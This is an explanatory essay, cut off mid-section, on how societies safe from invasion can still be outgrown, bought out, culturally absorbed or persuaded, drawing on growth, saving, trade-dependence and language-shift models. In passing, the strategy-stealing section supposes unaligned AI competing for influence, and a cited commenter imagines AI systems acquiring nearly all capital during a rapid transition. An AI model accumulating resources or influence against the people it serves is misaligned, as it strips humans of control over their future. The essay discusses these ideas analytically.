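# Economic, Cultural and Persuasive Erosion of Militarily Secure Societies

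## Why safety from invasion may not protect a way of life

Discussions of national survival usually concern whether a state can repel or deter an armed attack. A society that can do either is militarily secure, but it may still lose much of what its members value. Its neighbors may grow faster, buy its land and firms, draw its children into their own language and customs, or persuade its members to want something else. They can do all of this without military force, and most of it legally. Some writers on the long-term future think that such pressures could undo a way of life that no army could, and that a society that chooses not to expand is especially vulnerable to them.

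### Four routes

A society is outgrown when others grow so much faster that its share of total output or resources becomes small, even if its own wealth never falls. It is like a village grocer whose takings hold steady for thirty years while the village turns into a city. He is no poorer than before, but wholesalers stop returning his calls and the council stops consulting him.

A society is bought out when control of its land, firms or institutions passes to outsiders through voluntary sale or debt. On a coast where holidaymakers pay well, each fisherman has good reason to sell his cottage, but after enough sales the homes around the harbor belong to people who live elsewhere.

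Cultural absorption replaces a society's language, customs or identity through imitation, migration and intermarriage, without requiring any sale. For example, an immigrant's grandchildren may understand her language but answer in the one they speak with other children, and their own children may not understand hers at all.

Persuasion can change what people want. A devout student might leave home, spend a winter arguing with flatmates, and come back an unbeliever. Whether this is a problem depends on how it happened. Value erosion here means a change in what people care about that they would not have endorsed beforehand on careful reflection. The student's change is not erosion if it came from good arguments the student would have wanted to hear, but it probably is if it came from flattery or exhaustion.

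The routes also feed one another. Growth supplies the money for buying, and whoever buys the newspapers has a better chance of persuading.

### The society that waits

A society might hold back from expansion for religious or ecological reasons, or because it is content. The reason philosophers have discussed most is uncertainty about what is worth doing. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, describes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity, once safe from destroying itself, takes its time to consider which future it truly wants. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) collected advocates' estimates of how long this might take, which range from centuries to millions of years. In the meantime, humanity would not start anything ambitious and potentially irreversible, such as settling space. *How to make the future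 better* makes a more modest proposal to delay widespread space settlement and resource extraction to keep options open.

Hanson objects that irreversible change mostly comes from many small, correlated choices, which within decades add up to something nobody could practically undo. Preventing that for centuries would take coordination strong enough to count as world government. If he is right and that coordination never comes, some societies may wait while others expand. A society that waits would still be debating how best to use resources that its expansionist neighbors were already acquiring.

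Whether a society that is safe from invasion loses anything depends on what it hoped to keep. Armies protect territory, but a society can keep its borders and grow poor, or lose land and prosper. It can also grow richer while its share of total resources shrinks. A society that stayed on Earth while others settled the solar system might keep all its land and become richer each year, yet have only a tiny share of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. That figure comes from *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay describes how a country might come to dominate through growth alone, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. This may not matter to people who want only to farm their valley, but it must matter a great deal to those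 who hope to influence what happens outside it. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), making this point about AI. He argues that AI probably increases humans' absolute wealth, but that humans also care about their fraction of influence over the future.

A country may keep its land, wealth and share of the world even as its values change, until the founders' grandchildren want nothing that the founders wanted. It is also possible for a diaspora to keep its values without having a country.

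### The strategy-stealing assumption

An argument from symmetry suggests that anyone willing to compete can at least hold a constant share of influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred competitors are in the same position. Each can expect 1% of the total influence, so humans together can expect 99%.

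Christiano takes this strategy-stealing argument from Jessica Taylor and identifies its premise, that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" is a game theory term for doing what an opponent could have done in the same position. Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later how to use it, which makes the idea attractive to anyone who is still thinking about what to do with it.

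The premise is less reassuring than it looks for a restrained society, because it concerns what a group can achieve by matching its rival, and a society that declines to expand isn't doing that. Size also matters, because some strategies consist of favoring people who share one's values, and Christiano notes that a majority can copy these from a minority but not the other way around.

He lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure to align AI at all, but several others would be problems for a rich and safe society even without AI. People care about more than long-run influence, for example. If an AI with 1% of the resources puts everything into the future while humans put in a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 9%. An agent without scruples about how it acquires resources may also pull ahead of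 one that has them. A faction with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it receives half, and the majority cannot copy that threat. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the essay, traced this weakness to Taylor's argument, which requires one side's gain to be exactly the other's loss, whereas real conflicts can shrink the total.

Values also drift between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to bring them about, and Christiano calls this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. Strategy-stealing can also fail through persuasion, because an outsider may change what people want instead of fighting them, and because some values may spread more easily than others.

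He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is "a good enough approximation" to act on. Another commenter, Wei Dai, complained that people who invoke it, himself included, shift between claiming that humans can keep their share of influence and claiming that the result would then be acceptable. The difference matters greatly for a society that might keep its influence but lose track of what it wanted the influence for.

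### Whether good values can compete

In *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is less willing to treat the approximation as safe. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems faithfully serve whoever directs them. He expects human labor to lose out to AI labor in the long run, but he does not think this alone defeats human values. Parents who hire a guard for their children no longer do the guarding, but their values still direct it. He worries that some values might be at a disadvantage because of their content, even when the machines that serve them are as capable as anyone else's.

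Carlsmith distinguishes this from the more familiar problem with competition, in which everyone ends up worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement that each can trust helps both. Carlsmith calls an agent's values "locust-like" if it wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. No such agreement is possible with these agents, because the consumption is itself what they want. On reaching a galaxy, one might burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would refuse that trade and could fall behind. Whether burning the galaxy would add any speed depends on the physics of space travel, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise.

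Most of the disadvantages on his list do not need locusts:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which some agents mind and others do not.
- Good agents may have frail human bodies to protect.
- Rivals that do not care whether their values drift can save the expense of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
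- Agents that reflect less, or take less care, may win even while making mistakes by their own lights.

The final item comes close to describing the restrained society's predicament. Carlsmith concedes that the exercise is somewhat "cheat-sy", because he gets to pick the rival. A rival with bad values might have the same scruples or the same frail bodies, and then it would have no advantage.

The usual remedy is to prevent the competition, which he finds frightening. It could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Controls that strong could lead to totalitarian rule, or merely to the stagnation and incompetence of a guild that excludes everyone else. He is also unsure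 that anyone could make them work. Still, he concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal. A small society would also have to constrain neighbors who have not agreed to it.

Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that competition produced the good things that others expect it to destroy. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favored affection and kindness, along with the anger that punishes cheats. He expects something similar among many competing AIs if they have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, deal with one another repeatedly, and remember who behaved badly. He acknowledges that a large gap in power weakens the incentive to cooperate. A society that others have outgrown is the weaker party in such a gap. Carlsmith made a related point when an audience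 member proposed that markets reward goodness. He replied that markets satisfy people's preferences, but in proportion to the money behind them.

### What defense costs

How far a small society can safely ignore its neighbors depends on how hard it is to defend itself. In international security theory, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

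The balance between offense and defense can be expressed as a ratio, *r*, the number of dollars a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. At *r* = 2, offense dominates, and a society that can only match its attacker's spending will lose. At *r* = 0.1, defense dominates, and a tenth of the attacker's budget is enough. States that want only to keep what they have can all be safe at once when *r* is low, but even they feel pressure to expand or strike first when it is high.

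A neighbor's growth can outweigh a favorable ratio. Suppose that *r* is 0.1 and the neighbor becomes twenty times as rich as the defender. If both sides devote the same fraction of their income to the contest, the defender has half of what it needs. How far a society can be outgrown and remain militarily secure therefore depends on *r*.

The ratio of a defender's spending to an attacker's can also be applied to purchase, culture and persuasion, and it may differ for each. Mountains might let a country stop an army for a few cents per dollar the attacker spends, but not help against a neighbor's films, which the country might have to counter with ten dollars of its own broadcasting for every dollar the neighbor spends. Offense-defense theory was developed in the 1970s to explain the use of armed forces. Its classic form includes the claim that nonmilitary instruments are rarely powerful enough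 to threaten a major state's vital interests. This doesn't settle how those instruments affect minor states, or whether cheaper and more effective persuasion now threatens major states too.

### Three positions

Some people believe that a society that holds back from expanding gives up control of the future to others. In the discussion beneath *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might control the solar system, one commenter argues that everybody with self-replicating industry would have to grow as fast as possible or face a huge disadvantage. The commenter says a one-year gap would be decisive, and compares accepting it to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk likewise fears that a race to launch space probes would penalize those who want to reflect. On this view, a society that pauses unilaterally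 leaves the decision to whoever has thought about it least. A society that cares how things turn out should therefore expand first and reflect later, or make sure that nobody expands.

Others answer that secure holders keep what matters to them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are strongly defense-dominant, whoever holds them at the start could in principle hold them indefinitely, apart from what they trade or give away. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) extends this idea to values, suggesting that a society might have an AI system enforce its constitution and keep copies of the original system to check whether later versions have strayed. The commenter who worried about space probes nevertheless puts the chance that space favors the defense at perhaps 80%. On that estimate, leaving locusts unchecked would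 lose about a fifth of the future's value in expectation, and anyone content with a small part of the universe could keep it.

On a third view, absorption by free choice is no loss. If people sell, marry out, switch languages or change their minds because they prefer to, nobody has wronged them, and they have given up their way of life themselves. Christiano has some sympathy with this view when one generation replaces another. Present values exist because many earlier generations gave way to the next, so he is inclined to "pay it forward". People who believe they see further than their ancestors should allow that their descendants may see further still. Forethought raises the related concern that fixing values in place could hinder moral progress, which may depend on newcomers whose views their elders have not already settled. But if a brute-force search found an argument that could convince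 someone to devote the future to maximizing complexity, Christiano would not conclude that it was probably fine for that person to do so.

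## Economic models of being outgrown and bought out

A country can far outgrow its neighbors if its economy grows slightly faster than theirs for long enough. Take two countries with equal output, one growing at 3% a year and the other at 1%. After a century the first produces about seven times as much as the second, and after about 230 years a hundred times as much. The slower country's output also grows, nearly tripling in the first century and reaching about ten times its starting level by the end, but its share of the pair's combined output falls from half to 12% and then to 1%.

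Something similar has happened to the European Union, whose share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the White House report *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026). For that to happen, the rest of the world must have grown almost two percentage points a year faster than the EU, which is close to the gap in the example. Poor countries were catching up, but Germany and many other EU members also grew more slowly than other rich economies. The EU's share fell without an invasion, and Europeans were much richer in 2025 than in 1980.

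Exponential growth, in which output rises by a constant percentage each year, does not favor larger economies. If America's economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at 2%, it will still be eight times as large in a century. A society that has fallen behind can therefore stop losing ground by matching its neighbors' growth rate, though in some models of an economy run by AI this is not enough.

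### If larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay by Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, considers an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work that people do. Such an economy can spend its output on more robots, which raise its output, which pays for still more robots. He represents this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The formula implies that output grows at the rate kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology:

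| kt | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Smaller country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 14% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 2% |

At kt = 0.5 the larger country's output becomes infinite, while the smaller country's has only doubled. Real growth would hit physical limits first, so the formula can describe only a phase. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. The model has little support from recent history, since many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years. But those countries grew by putting underused workers to better use, an advantage they would lose if machines did the work.

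Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country acquired the new technology at once and the others traded among themselves, they would outgrow America. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%.) America and its allies together already produce more than half. On this account, a small society's prospects depend heavily on its choice of trading partners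 and very little on its own size.

Second, no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chip production is spread across many countries, and an America that cut itself off would have to rediscover how the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output to a third. But a country that had more than half of the world's output would still have more than half afterward, and if its output doubled every year, it would soon recover. It might not have to stop trading, either. Since it could walk away more easily than its partners, it could insist on terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

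Davidson takes the third objection, the spread of technology, much more seriously. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Those companies would be eager to sell, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories, which would then make the new robots there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology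 to itself. A bloc of allies might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do so after a coup.

Some readers of the essay thought copying would come too late. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a product apart and reproduce it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, perhaps the leader's own. They disagree largely about whether, and how soon, other countries would have access to AI nearly as good as the leader's.

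The readers also doubted that it matters where the robots are built. European colonizers built factories, mines, plantations and railroads on African, American and Indian soil, sometimes through peaceful trade. Most of the world's labor and raw materials lay outside Europe in 1500, but their owners did not get most of the gains. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but noted that the German government could tax whatever was produced in Germany. Colonial governments did not answer to the people they taxed, and colonial companies could usually call on troops. A militarily secure society is better placed because it can tax and regulate the factories on its soil, although their owners may build new ones elsewhere.

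The last objection is that a bloc which outgrows the world sets a precedent for its own members. Suppose a hundred people each control 1% of output. Fifty-one could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc held together by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government can prevent parts of it from breaking away.

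Davidson's separate argument about space does not depend on accelerating growth. If countries claimed the solar system's energy in proportion to their output, their shares would stay the same but become permanent. A country that held 90% of world output because of a technological lead could expect others to catch up once it reached the limits of technology, but not if it had used the lead to acquire 90% of the energy. Davidson isn't sure whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of the resources, which would depend on how much the first to arrive can keep.

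### Saving, selling and borrowing

A society's share of wealth can also shrink because it spends more of its returns than its neighbors do, even if their investments are no better. Suppose two societies start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, but one saves 90% of the return and the other saves half. Their wealth grows at 4.5% and 2.5% a year. The second society's share falls from half to 12% after one century and 2% after two, although its own wealth grows twelvefold in the first century. It also consumes more than the first society for about eighty years, so the people who chose to spend more may never see a reason to regret it.

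In that example the second society doesn't have to sell anything. It starts to be bought out only when it spends more than it earns. If each year it earned 5% of its wealth and spent 6%, it would have to sell or mortgage 1% of its property a year, and after 230 years only a tenth would be left.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) worked out the effects of such differences by imagining families that live forever, each discounting future enjoyment at its own constant rate. At a rate of 0.7% a year, for example, an enjoyment today counts about twice as much as the same enjoyment in a century. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves and its spending rises over time. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends its capital, then borrows as much as it can.

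Ramsey assumed that some income x1 is enough for complete satisfaction, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive on less than x2. The economy can reach equilibrium only when every family's income is either x1 or x2. With n families, of which m are more patient than the interest rate requires, total income must then equal m·x1 + (n − m)·x2. Society therefore divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." This division arises without cheating or coercion, among families that began with the same opportunities.

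In later versions of the model, impatient households fare better, provided that they cannot borrow. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, found that the most patient household then ends up with all the capital, while the others live on their wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that in continuous time the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the initial distribution. They contrast Becker's result with one by Truman Bewley, who let households borrow and found that all but the most patient eventually consume nothing. Households that can borrow against everything they will ever earn can lose their wages as well as their land.

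These results depend on the details of the model. Mitra and Sorger cite examples in which time advances in steps, such as years, and the less patient households never permanently run down their capital. The economist Hayashi nevertheless calls the long-run implication of the standard saving model "uneasy." With a constant interest rate, some households' wealth falls toward zero or subsistence while others' grows without limit.

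A society that refrains from expanding may still be patient. It might live modestly, invest its surplus abroad and gradually acquire its neighbors' firms without settling anyone else's land. A society that is waiting in order to decide what matters has strong reason to do this, because savings are among the most flexible forms of influence. However, it would be financing the expansion it had declined to undertake. If it objects to expansion on moral or ecological grounds, investing in a company that mines asteroids does not resolve that objection.

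### When wages stop mattering

In Becker's model, wages give people without property a living and link their fortunes to those of the rich. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as thrifty people accumulate capital, the return on capital falls and wages rise. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue that this explains why inherited fortunes have not taken over the economy. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of income and workers the rest. If machines can eventually do all work, capital will no longer need labor, and its owners' share of income will approach 100%.

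Poorer countries would then lose their usual means of catching up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Once machines can run without workers, Trammell and Patel expect relative incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person. Owning minerals would be of limited help, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners already own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

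In such a world, a society could not recover from a mistake by working. A family that squanders an inheritance today can get jobs, but if wages matter little, one generation's overspending may leave its descendants permanently behind. Trammell and Patel expect people to respond by putting wealth in trusts that their heirs cannot quickly spend. A society could do the same with a national endowment, but this would bind grandchildren who might have good reasons to spend the money.

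Saving as much as one's neighbors may not be enough either, because the way people invest also affects how fast their wealth grows. Under the Kelly rule, an investor risks the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For an investment that is equally likely to double or to halve, that means staking half of one's money each time. After one good result and one bad, $100 becomes $112.50, while an investor who stakes everything or nothing still has $100. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. A cautious society that keeps its savings somewhere safe will fall behind one that takes well-judged risks.

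Large investors may also have better opportunities. In the United States, private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and ordinary savers cannot easily buy shares in them. Taxing the owners could reduce this advantage, but Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile and therefore harder to tax. An investor who dislikes a tax can already send all new investment to another country, but with today's 5% return, it takes about a decade before the other country has twice as much of his capital. With a 100% return, it would take less than a year. In Davidson's example, the German government might be able to tax the first robot factory, but investors could build later ones abroad.

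Critics of Trammell and Patel's essay want to separate the assumptions behind its conclusions. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that labor's share of income will go to zero from the claim that only a worldwide progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Someone could accept the first claim without the second. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions. A commenter on the essay challenges one of these, that humans will still own the capital. The commenter expects AI systems to have better information during a rapid transition and to end up with nearly all the capital. If so, thrifty societies would lose their property just as extravagant ones would.

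Forecasts of AI's near-term effects are much less dramatic. Most of the estimates collected by the Council of Economic Advisers are of an increase in output between about 1% and 45%, usually over ten years. These are increases in the level of output, which would not necessarily grow faster afterward. Even if America got the full 45% and its neighbors got nothing, their relative size would change only as much as if America grew two percentage points a year faster for 19 years. In a model by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, which the Council cites, America gains most if AI mainly replaces unskilled labor, and countries also diverge in that case. This is consistent with Trammell and Patel's view of where poor countries' advantage lies.

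The Council also cites Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that an economy in which machines did all human tasks would grow by 45% a year, though it leaves that possibility outside its own analysis. At that rate, a country would take less than 13 years, instead of 230, to become a hundred times the size of an initially equal neighbor growing at 1%. A society that plans to reflect for a century can tolerate the ordinary forecasts, but if Hanson is right, it would be outgrown early in that century.

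### Dependence on a larger partner

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a larger country can get its way without buying or invading anything. Both partners gain from trade, but stopping may hurt one much more than the other. Suppose a small country sells goods worth 20% of its output to a neighbor with twenty times its output. The same goods are worth 1% of the neighbor's output. If the neighbor stops buying, it has to find another supplier for a minor import, while the small country has to find new customers for a fifth of what it makes. The neighbor may never have to threaten to stop buying, because a government that knows what it could lose will think carefully before offending its main customer.

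Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe. He argued that even trade at ordinary prices makes the smaller partner dependent if it would find that trade hard to replace. Germany paid more than world prices for the region's exports, and some readers have concluded that its influence came from these subsidies. Hirschman agreed that subsidies could buy influence but denied that they were necessary.

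Being outgrown makes such dependence more lopsided even if trade stays the same. If the neighbor in the example becomes seven times larger while the small country does not grow, the small country's exports to it are worth about 0.14% of the neighbor's output instead of 1%, but they are still a fifth of the small country's output.

Even a small country has influence if it makes something its partners cannot replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML. This gives middle powers, which are too small to lead in AI but have something the leaders need, a reason to protect their specialties. It also gives the leaders a reason to find substitutes. Hirschman described a "supply effect," in which a country uses trade to stockpile resources and to shift its dealings toward reliable partners. Writing for interest.co.nz, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen sees the same effect in today's stockpiles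 of rare earths and efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. Countries can now also be dependent on international capital markets, which were in disarray when Hirschman wrote. The United States exploited Russia's reliance on these markets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Middle powers can also join a leader's bloc. The Council of Economic Advisers describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes semiconductor equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centers. It reports that members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. This doesn't show that membership helped, since fast-growing countries may have been more likely to join. In Davidson's model, a small country does better inside the largest bloc than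 outside it, but in Hirschman's account, joining gives the bloc's leader more influence over that country.

### What a smaller share costs

Suppose a society's borders and property are completely secure and its wealth never falls. If its members want only to farm their valley, they may lose nothing when their neighbors grow. They may even gain, since they can buy better medicines and cheaper machines.

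The loss comes first in goods whose supply is fixed. Neighbors who become richer can build more cars but not more coastline, and Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the world's most beautiful beaches while ignoring ordinary houses in Kansas City. If a plot of land is worth ten years of a local family's income, and its price follows incomes in a country growing at 3% while local incomes grow at 1%, then in a century it will be worth more than seventy years of a local family's income. A family that already owns the land could become rich by selling it, but its children could never afford to buy it back, and local families without land could not afford any. Secure property rights therefore protect owners' holdings, but the rising price gives each owner a growing reason to sell and leave. A society can limit sales to foreigners, but its members then give up the higher price that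 foreigners would pay.

Dependence is harder to avoid, because a society can become dependent without selling anything. Even if it trades only for medicines, its supplier might use that dependence to press for changes to its schools. The society can reduce the danger by using several suppliers or keeping large stocks, though this is somewhat less efficient. It could also go without the medicines, but some of its members would die earlier.

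A society that is holding back to keep its options open stands to lose most when resources that nobody yet owns are divided. If countries divide them in proportion to wealth, the society that now has half of all wealth would receive half if the division happened today, 12% if it happened in a century and 2% if it happened in two centuries. Saving more after the division would not help, because nothing would be left to claim. An early agreement to divide the resources by population, or to reserve a part for latecomers, would protect the society if the larger countries kept to it, but they would gain more from breaking it as they grew.

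The models leave out culture's effect on preferences, which might matter more than any of these losses. In Ramsey's model, each family's discount rate never changes, and a commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay objects that economists generally treat preferences as fixed even though culture shapes them. The children of a thrifty and contented people might watch how their rich neighbors live, decide that contentment was only a lack of ambition, and sell the land their parents refused to sell at any price.

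## Models of how one culture replaces another

Unlike the economic models, models of cultural change allow people's habits and preferences to shift. They treat languages and customs as things people learn from one another and track which ones spread, but they leave out prices and property.

### Whom people copy

Nobody can try every way of living, so people use rules of thumb to decide whom to imitate. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) lists copying the successful and copying the majority among the most important of these rules.

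When people copy the successful, their rich neighbors gain influence they may never have sought. A farmer who wants to live like the merchants across the border doesn't know which of their habits made them rich, so he may adopt their clothes and their willingness to work on holy days along with their bookkeeping.

Copying the majority protects local customs as long as outsiders are few. Suppose that each child learns from three random adults and does whatever at least two of them do. A foreign custom that 30% of adults practice will fall to 22% in the next generation, then to 12% and 4%. Steady migration can still make the custom spread. If newcomers who practice it make up 10% of the adults in every generation, the share of children who take it up levels off at about 7%. If they make up 12%, the custom spreads slowly and reaches a majority after 26 generations. At 20%, it reaches a majority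 after only five. The threshold is one adult in nine, but a society just above it would look much like one just below it for the first century.

A society can also lose members through migration, even if those who stay don't change their habits. *Model 11*, an online tutorial on competition between groups, gives the example of societies that attract more migrants because they have better welfare systems.

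When groups intermarry, the outcome depends on how mixed couples raise their children. Suppose that every couple has two children and that 30% of a minority's members marry outsiders. If half of the children of mixed couples grow up in the minority, the minority stays the same size. If only a quarter do, it shrinks by 15% per generation and halves in a little over four generations. Larger families can make up the loss, as they have in some closed religious communities.

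### A language's tipping point

Languages are convenient for testing such models, because censuses count their speakers. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, considered a population in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y and anyone may switch. Their equation is

dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·x^a·s − x·c·(1 − x)^a·(1 − s)

Here x is the fraction of people who speak X, 1 − x is the fraction who speak Y, and t is time. The status of X, s, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects its speakers' social and economic opportunities; the status of Y is 1 − s. The constant c sets the overall speed of switching. The exponent a determines how strongly the number of people who speak a language affects the likelihood that others switch to it. At a = 1.31, doubling the number of X speakers makes a given Y speaker about two and a half times as likely to switch. The first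 term is the flow of people into X, and the second is the flow out.

The flows balance when x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1)). If X has a status of 0.6 and a is 1.31, the right-hand side is (0.4/0.6)^3.23, or about 0.27, which makes x about 21%. This balance is unstable. If fewer than 21% of people speak X, more people leave it than join it, and it dies out. If more than 21% do, X keeps growing until nobody speaks Y. A language with moderately better prospects can therefore displace one that nearly four-fifths of the population still speaks.

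A neighbor's economic growth could start this process even if no one new arrives from there. Suppose that 10% of a small society speaks the neighbor's language, which has a status of 0.6. That share is below the tipping point, so it is falling. If the neighbor's prosperity raises the language's status to 0.7, the tipping point drops to 6%, and the 10% share begins to grow.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. In some places they had several censuses, and in others only one, from which they inferred the past by comparing age groups. For Quechua in Peru they used the fraction of Catholic masses that priests offered in it. The exponent came out surprisingly similar everywhere, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. But even that much variation moves the tipping point a long way:

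| Status of the incoming language | Tipping point if a = 1.06 | If a = 1.31 | If a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.7 | under 0.001% | 6% | 18% |

If a were below 1, there would be no tipping point and both languages would survive. So the 21% figure illustrates the mechanism, and a government should not use it as a safety limit.

The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the languages were already endangered and a curve with four adjustable numbers can follow most smooth declines. One of the four is status, which Abrams and Strogatz estimated from the decline itself, so they could not use it to show that low status had caused the decline. Showing that would require a separate measure of status, such as the wages of people who speak only Quechua.

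### Keeping both languages

The main objection is that many people speak two languages. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but thought most consisted of groups that had lived apart and only recently begun to mix. In their view, such societies are in the early stages of losing a language.

Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, offered Galicia, in northwest Spain, as a counterexample. Most people there spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish. Both languages descend from Latin, and someone who speaks only Galician can hold a limited conversation with someone who speaks only Castilian, unlike monolingual speakers of Welsh and English.

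Mira and Paredes therefore added a bilingual group and a similarity parameter, k, which runs from 0 to 1. Among monolinguals who take up the other language, a fraction k keep their own as well and the rest abandon it. When k is 0, the model reduces to that of Abrams and Strogatz. The weaker language dies if k is below a threshold that depends on the languages' status. Above that threshold, a bilingual group can survive indefinitely.

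Their best fit to Galician data from before 1978 gave Galician a status of 0.26, with a similarity (k) of 0.80 and a at 1.50. With these values, the equations predict that Galician would eventually have disappeared, because a language with that status needs a similarity of about 0.86 to survive. It would have survived at a status of about 0.34, and at 0.4 about three in five people would have ended up bilingual. Galician's status did begin to rise around 1978, with political support that included making it an official language alongside Castilian.

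Small differences can also decide the outcome when the languages are nearly equal in status. *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010) uses a later version of the model and gives an example in which 15% of people speak only the weaker language. That language dies out if 1% of the population is bilingual at the start, but survives if 2% is. This version holds status constant and ignores migration and differences in birth rates, any of which could easily shift the starting shares by more than one percentage point.

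Both sides of this dispute agree that a society can influence a language's status. Abrams and Strogatz cite Quebec, where policy, education and advertising slowed the decline of French. Their equation also allowed both languages to persist when they let a language's status rise in response to its decline. A small society therefore doesn't have to keep the neighbor's language out if it can raise the status of its own language enough.

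### Imitating better-off neighbors

Some norms, unlike languages, make a whole group better off. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) asked how such a norm could spread from one group to another when the first people to follow it gain little.

Suppose everyone in one village lends tools, and each villager earns 10. In a second village nobody lends, and each earns 4. A lone lender in the second village would earn nothing, because he would lend his tools and nobody would lend him theirs. Villagers earn more by lending than by not lending only if more than 40% of the village lends. If people compare themselves only with fellow villagers, the second village will never change.

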